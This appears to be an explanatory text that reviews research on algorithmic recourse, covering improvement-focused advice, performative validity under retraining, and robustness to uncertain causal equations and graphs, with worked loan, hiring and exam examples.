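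König and colleagues therefore add the real outcome Y to the causal model and change the condition that an action has to meet:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | the person's present features) ≥ γ

For a loan, Y = 1 means the person repays, and γ is the required probability of repayment, such as 0.95. Nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan they did not get, so the calculation weights both possibilities by their probability. The method only recommends changes to causes of Y, since changing anything else takes effort without affecting Y.

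People who improve still need the model to accept them. Suppose that the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement γ, and that the model accepts scores above t. Let η be the share of people it accepts. Their scores are at most 1 and everyone else's are at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the people who act. With γ = 0.75, the guarantee falls to 50%. The assumption about the average score holds for an ideal model across a group of similar people if no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome. To give the guarantee to one individual, the decision-maker needs a model that also uses the person's earlier features and the action they took.

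König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets for which they knew the true causal model. In three of them, people could easily change features that indicated the outcome but didn't cause it. On these three, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no improvement, while the improvement-focused method reliably did. In a dataset about hiring programmers, for example, the first two methods only ever recommended that applicants add more contributions to their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

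In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so people could not game the prediction. Causal recourse did lead to improvement there, but only for about half the people, because it aimed for a score of 0.5.

The new method, which aims at improvement, had an average cost of about 4.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 for the others. An applicant who only wants the job has reason to prefer the easier advice, and König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. But they argue that easier advice is risky for the applicant. When they fitted other models to the same data, with similar accuracy, these models often rejected people who had followed the first two methods, but accepted people who had followed the new method almost as often as before.

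### When many people follow the advice

A decision-maker that retrains its model will eventually use data from people who followed its advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied whether the new model would still accept these people in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They proved that, without hidden common causes, following the advice can make it invalid in only two ways.

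One problem is that the recommendation tells people to change an effect of the outcome. For example, software can automatically add daily contributions to a GitHub profile. If many applicants use it, an active profile stops being a sign of skill, and the retrained model learns to ignore it. The applicants who followed the advice then no longer benefit from it.

The other way can happen even if people only change causes. It arises when the decision or the advice depends on an effect of the outcome. In the paper's example, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. Applicants without a degree have an active GitHub profile only if they are qualified, so the model rejects those with neither. A degree would qualify only 18% of this rejected group. If they all get one anyway, their applications look the same as those of earlier graduates, and they lower the share of graduates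 who are qualified. Once they make up 20% of the training data, only about 43% of the people with a degree and an active profile are qualified. The new model rejects all of these people, including those who had their degree from the start.

König and colleagues showed that advice to change only causes is safe under some further assumptions. One is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are redrawn before the next decision. Another holds for many common kinds of equation, including linear ones with an added unobserved term.

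They then tested the three methods on five kinds of artificial data and on a model of college admissions fitted to real records. A third of the data for retraining came from people who had acted. In the admissions test, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. The rate did not change in any test for the improvement-focused method. The fall was this large partly because the researchers assumed that changing an effect took less effort than changing a cause. The methods would differ less where improvement is the easier option.

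This problem can be addressed by changing either the advice or the model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people's responses to it. In their setting, a linear model gives each person a score, and people take the action that best balances its cost against the higher score it brings. The lender then retrains the model on the new features and outcomes, and repeats the process.

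They proved that full retraining settles close to a stable model, given enough data, if

κ < m / (βΛ)

Here κ measures how strongly people respond, m and β describe the shape of the function that training minimises, and Λ is larger when actions take little effort or have strong causal effects. The condition is very conservative. In the experiments, it guaranteed success only for κ below about 10⁻⁸, but retraining often settled at much higher values of κ.

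On simulated loan data, full retraining settled quickly when κ was small but did not settle at 5, 10 or 15. On data based on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every value tested. Smaller, gradual updates moved steadily towards a stable model on both datasets. The stronger people's responses were, the more the stable model outperformed one that ignored them.

The simulated data also showed the pattern from the salary example. When Avasarala and colleagues made it impossible to act on savings directly, savings still changed substantially because people acted on the causes of savings. They took the causal graph as given, estimated the strength of each arrow from the data, and left uncertainty about the graph to future work.

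## Recommending an action when the causal model is uncertain

A real lender does not know the equations that link an applicant's features and has to estimate them from its records. Small errors matter because the easiest action that works usually only just meets the lender's threshold. In the earlier loan example, a salary of $85,000 was exactly enough if people save 30% of what they earn. If they save 25%, the same raise brings the applicant's total to only $222,500, and the lender refuses again. A slightly larger raise, to about $86,100, would be enough in both cases. The chapter's methods similarly recommend actions that take more effort but are more likely to succeed.

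### Why more data cannot guarantee success

If an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work unless they know the true equations, no matter how much data they have or of what type (Proposition 3 in the chapter). Karimi and colleagues prove this with two models that produce identical data but different predictions for one person. Plečko and colleagues give a simpler pair.

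Let X be 1 if a person has taken a training course and 0 if not, and let W be a score that the course affects. (The original example is abstract, and the course is only an illustration.) The classifier approves anyone with W of at least 1. The unobserved term U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Model A: W := X + U

Model B: W := X + U if X = 0, but W := X − U if X = 1

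The bell curve is symmetric, so U and −U have the same distribution. In both models, scores therefore centre on 0 without the course and on 1 with it, and a lender's records fit both equally well. A randomised experiment would not distinguish the models either, because half the people assigned to the course would reach a score of 1 in both.

A person with X = 0 and W = 0.5 has U = 0.5 in both models. If this person takes the course, Model A predicts a score of 1.5 and approval, while Model B predicts 0.5 and another refusal. The models give opposite predictions for almost everybody, because the course works for people with a positive U in Model A and a negative U in Model B. To find out which model is right, a researcher would have to see the same person with and without the course in identical circumstances.

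Even if the true equations are known, the result of a person's action can remain uncertain when several values of the unobserved terms fit that person's features.

One option is to assume that the unobserved term is added to the rest of the equation, which rules out Model B. The data in this example cannot confirm that assumption. Only one of the chapter's two methods relies on it, but both assume that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes.

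### Averaging over possible equations

The simplest approach is to estimate each equation in the causal model with a single line or curve and treat it as the truth. Karimi and colleagues use linear regression and kernel regression, which can fit curves, as point-estimate baselines.

Their own method for individuals uses a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over many possible curves. Curves that pass close to the data get more weight, and the distribution is wider where there are few data points. Each feature has the form

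X_r := f_r(direct causes of X_r) + U_r

with a Gaussian process for the unknown function f_r and a bell curve for U_r.

When the causal model is uncertain, the three steps for computing a structural counterfactual give a range of results. In the loan example, the applicant's unobserved term is $2,500 if people save 30% of their salary, but $6,250 if they save 25%. The method samples many such possibilities, follows each one through the causal graph from causes to effects, and computes the resulting classifier score. It accepts an action if the average score is high enough.

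The method searches for the least demanding action that passes by taking each set of features in turn and gradually adjusting their values. Gradual adjustment requires a classifier whose score changes smoothly. For a random forest, whose score changes in jumps, Karimi and colleagues try a grid of values instead.

### Estimating the effect on similar people

The subpopulation method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates an action's average result for people who share all the features that the action cannot affect, rather than predicting the result for one particular person.

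The method draws new values for the features that the action does affect, based on each feature's direct causes. This requires only the distribution of each feature given those causes, which the lender can estimate from its records if the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes. Karimi and colleagues estimate these distributions with conditional variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that take the values of the causes and some random numbers and return a plausible value for the feature.

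With either Model A or Model B, this method correctly predicts that half of the people who take the course will succeed, but it cannot identify which half.

An analyst estimating an action's effect on a person has to leave out the person's present values for features that the action will change. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, V₃ can be 1 only if V₁ is 1, and then only half the time. If someone who has 0 for both sets V₁ to 1, V₃ has an even chance of becoming 1. An analyst who looked only at people with V₁ = 1 and V₃ = 0, because V₃ is 0 for this person now, would wrongly conclude that V₃ never changes.

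Leaving out these values also discards useful information, such as the fact that the loan applicant has saved $2,500 more than the equation predicts. The method would recommend a salary of $90,000, which a typical person needs, although $85,000 is enough for this applicant. Another applicant with the same salary, whose savings are $2,500 below the prediction, would get the same recommendation but need $95,000.

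Karimi and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods based on what the unobserved term U represents. If U mostly represents lasting facts about the person, the individual method is appropriate. If it includes conditions that may change before the next application, the subpopulation method may be better. The subpopulation method is also safer without good reason to think that U is simply added. An analyst can make this choice separately for each feature.

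### The safety margin

Both methods accept an action if

mean score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

where γ is a number that sets how cautious the advice should be. With γ = 2, an action with a mean score of 0.62 passes if the standard deviation is 0.05, because the threshold is then 0.60. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold is 0.66 and the action fails.

When γ is set to 0, the condition is about the average score, so a few high scores can make up for many low ones. The chapter says that a 50% chance of crossing the decision boundary is then enough, but this is not true in general. If an action leads to a score of 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 with probability 0.6, the mean is 0.52, and the action passes even though the chance of approval is only 40%.

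If γ is positive, an action that passes has at least a γ²/(1 + γ²) chance of approval, by Cantelli's inequality. This is 80% for γ = 2 and about 86% for γ = 2.5. However, these figures hold only if the mean and standard deviation are right, and both come from the fitted model.

### Results on simulated data

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, because measuring validity requires the true equations. Their largest test used a loan model inspired by a German credit dataset, with seven variables: age, gender, education, income, savings, and the amount and duration of the loan. They gave every method the correct causal graph and set γ to 2.5 for the probabilistic methods.

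The table shows average results over 100 runs with three classifiers. Linear logistic regression scores applicants using a weighted sum of their features. Cost is the size of the recommended change, as a percentage of each feature's range in the data.

| Method | Logistic regression: validity | Cost | Neural network: validity | Cost | Random forest: validity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
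| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Linear point estimate | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Kernel point estimate | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 | 92% | 15.1 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Subpopulation method | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 | 100% | 17.9 |

With logistic regression, four out of five recommendations from the linear point estimate failed, even though their average effort was only 0.4 points below that of the best possible actions. An action that aims exactly at the boundary fails if the estimate is even slightly too optimistic. The Gaussian processes avoided these failures with about 14% more effort than the true equations required, and the subpopulation method took 50% more.

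The 19% is an extreme case, since the same point estimate reached 94% with a random forest. The comparison also favours the probabilistic methods because only they had a safety margin. Karimi and colleagues found that validity fell when they lowered γ. They did not test adding a fixed margin to the point estimate, which might have closed some of the gap.

With logistic regression, the subpopulation method succeeded 93% of the time when Karimi and colleagues ran it with the true equations. Its failures therefore probably come from giving similar people the same advice rather than from poor estimates.

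Three smaller tests, each with three variables and γ = 2, varied the form of the true equations. The linear point estimate had a validity of 100% when the equations were linear, but 54% when they were curved. The third test was designed to violate the Gaussian processes' main assumption, that the unobserved term is simply added. The subpopulation method reached 100% there, only five points more than the Gaussian processes at 95%, while kernel regression reached 70%. Their costs were almost the same, at 13.6, 13.4 and 13.2 respectively. The linear point estimate did surprisingly well in this test, with 98%, so a method can work even when its assumptions are false.

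### When circumstances change between attempts

The individual method keeps all of a person's unobserved circumstances (U) fixed, while the subpopulation method resamples all of those for the features that the action affects. Plečko and colleagues argue that real cases usually lie in between, because some of these circumstances last and others do not.

Their example is a student who fails an exam and can attend office hours before retaking it. The score is

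T := X + 2U₁ − U₂ + U₃

where X is 1 for students who attend office hours, and U₁, U₂ and U₃ stand for ability, stress and sleep. Each of the three follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend and scored 0 would score exactly 1 after attending if nothing else changed, so the individual method predicts a certain pass.

Now suppose ability stays the same but stress and sleep are different on the day of the second exam. The first score of 0 gives only partial information about the student's ability. The new score then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, and the probability of passing falls from 1 to 1/2.

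The chance is exactly one half because this student's predicted score was right at the pass mark. A student who first scored 0.5 would also be certain to pass if nothing else changed, but has only about a 57% chance when stress and sleep vary. The same variation gives a student who first scored −1, who would otherwise be certain to fail again, about a 36% chance of passing.

To make predictions in such cases, Plečko and colleagues find the rank of a person's value among people with the same direct causes, draw a new rank related to the old one, and convert the new rank back into a value. A number τ sets how closely the two ranks are related. At τ = 1, the person keeps the same rank, and at τ = 0, the old rank has no influence on the new one.

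A lender cannot learn τ from ordinary records because they show each person only once. It can try several values and see how much the predicted chance of approval changes. It can also collect what Plečko and colleagues call recourse data, which record the same people before and after they act.

Recourse data could sometimes distinguish between models that Proposition 3 treats as indistinguishable. If U lasts from one attempt to the next, people who score high before the course will also score high after it in Model A, but will score low in Model B. Karimi and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody can observe a person's counterfactual result, but recourse data nearly show it when circumstances hardly change.

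Recourse data have their own bias, since only people who were refused have a reason to act, and not all of them do. The methods account for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features. If more determined people are more likely to act, and determination is not recorded, the estimates may be wrong.

The rank method also assumes that the changing circumstances follow the same distribution at both attempts. This fails if, for example, people do better on a test because they have taken it before. Using a model fitted to home-equity credit data, Plečko and colleagues simulated such a case by making everybody's rank rise at the second attempt. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs of before-and-after records, their statistical test usually detected the problem. A method that learned directly from the pairs then predicted the results better than the rank method, but it needs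 many more pairs.

The population can also change while a person is acting on a recommendation. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) give the example of a degree, which takes years to finish. By then, inflation or other trends may have made the original advice inadequate. In their simulations, both of the chapter's approaches became less reliable as trends grew stronger, even in versions designed to tolerate uncertainty about the person's features. Of the methods they analysed, only a subpopulation method that also forecasts the trend could remain reliable, and it needs a good estimate of how the population will change.

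### When the causal graph is uncertain

All the chapter's methods start from one known causal graph, but the data often fit several graphs equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, including Karimi, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. The data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes a little more effort but works under both graphs, because the direction of the arrow between the two variables no longer matters.

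Li and colleagues fit Gaussian processes to every graph consistent with the data. Their strict method recommends an action only if it passes the safety-margin condition under all of these graphs. Sometimes no action passes, for example when the applicant can change only one feature and, under some graph, that feature has no effect on anything the classifier uses. Their relaxed method therefore requires an action to pass under only a chosen share of the graphs.

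In their largest test, Li and colleagues used 20 features that formed a chain, and 20 different graphs fitted the data. They simulated 1,000 people who had been refused and compared the strict method with one that required agreement among 80% of the graphs.

| Method | People offered an action | Actions that truly worked | Actions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graphs | 341 | 251 | 90 |
| 80% of graphs | 436 | 184 | 252 |

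The relaxed method offered advice to 95 more people than the strict method, but 67 fewer people succeeded. An action could pass the relaxed method's test despite failing under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. All 436 of the relaxed method's actions passed a second check on new samples from the fitted models, but only 229 of the strict method's 341 did, so passing this check was a poor guide to real success. The relaxed method's success rate also varied greatly among the ten simulated systems.

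Relaxing the requirement can also help. Li and colleagues considered eight graphs for a version of the loan model where people could not act on savings directly. The strict method offered an action to only 19 of 1,000 people, and 17 succeeded. When only half the graphs had to agree, 202 people were offered an action and 186 succeeded. The likely reason is that in four of the graphs, savings affect income rather than the other way round, so a raise does not increase savings. The true graph was among the other four. When five graphs had to agree, the number of successes fell to 29.

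Averaging the classifier's score over the graphs, instead of counting the graphs under which an action passes, can give much worse results. In a three-variable test with known equations for each graph, averaging produced an action for 99.3% of people, but only 4.0% of the actions worked. A high score under one graph offset refusals under others, as in the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.2. In the same test, the strict method produced an action for 91.7% of people, and every action worked.

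Even the strict method protects people only if the true graph is on the list. Li and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes and that they start with the correct list of graphs that fit the data. The method also has to check every graph on the list, and the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of arrows whose direction is unknown.
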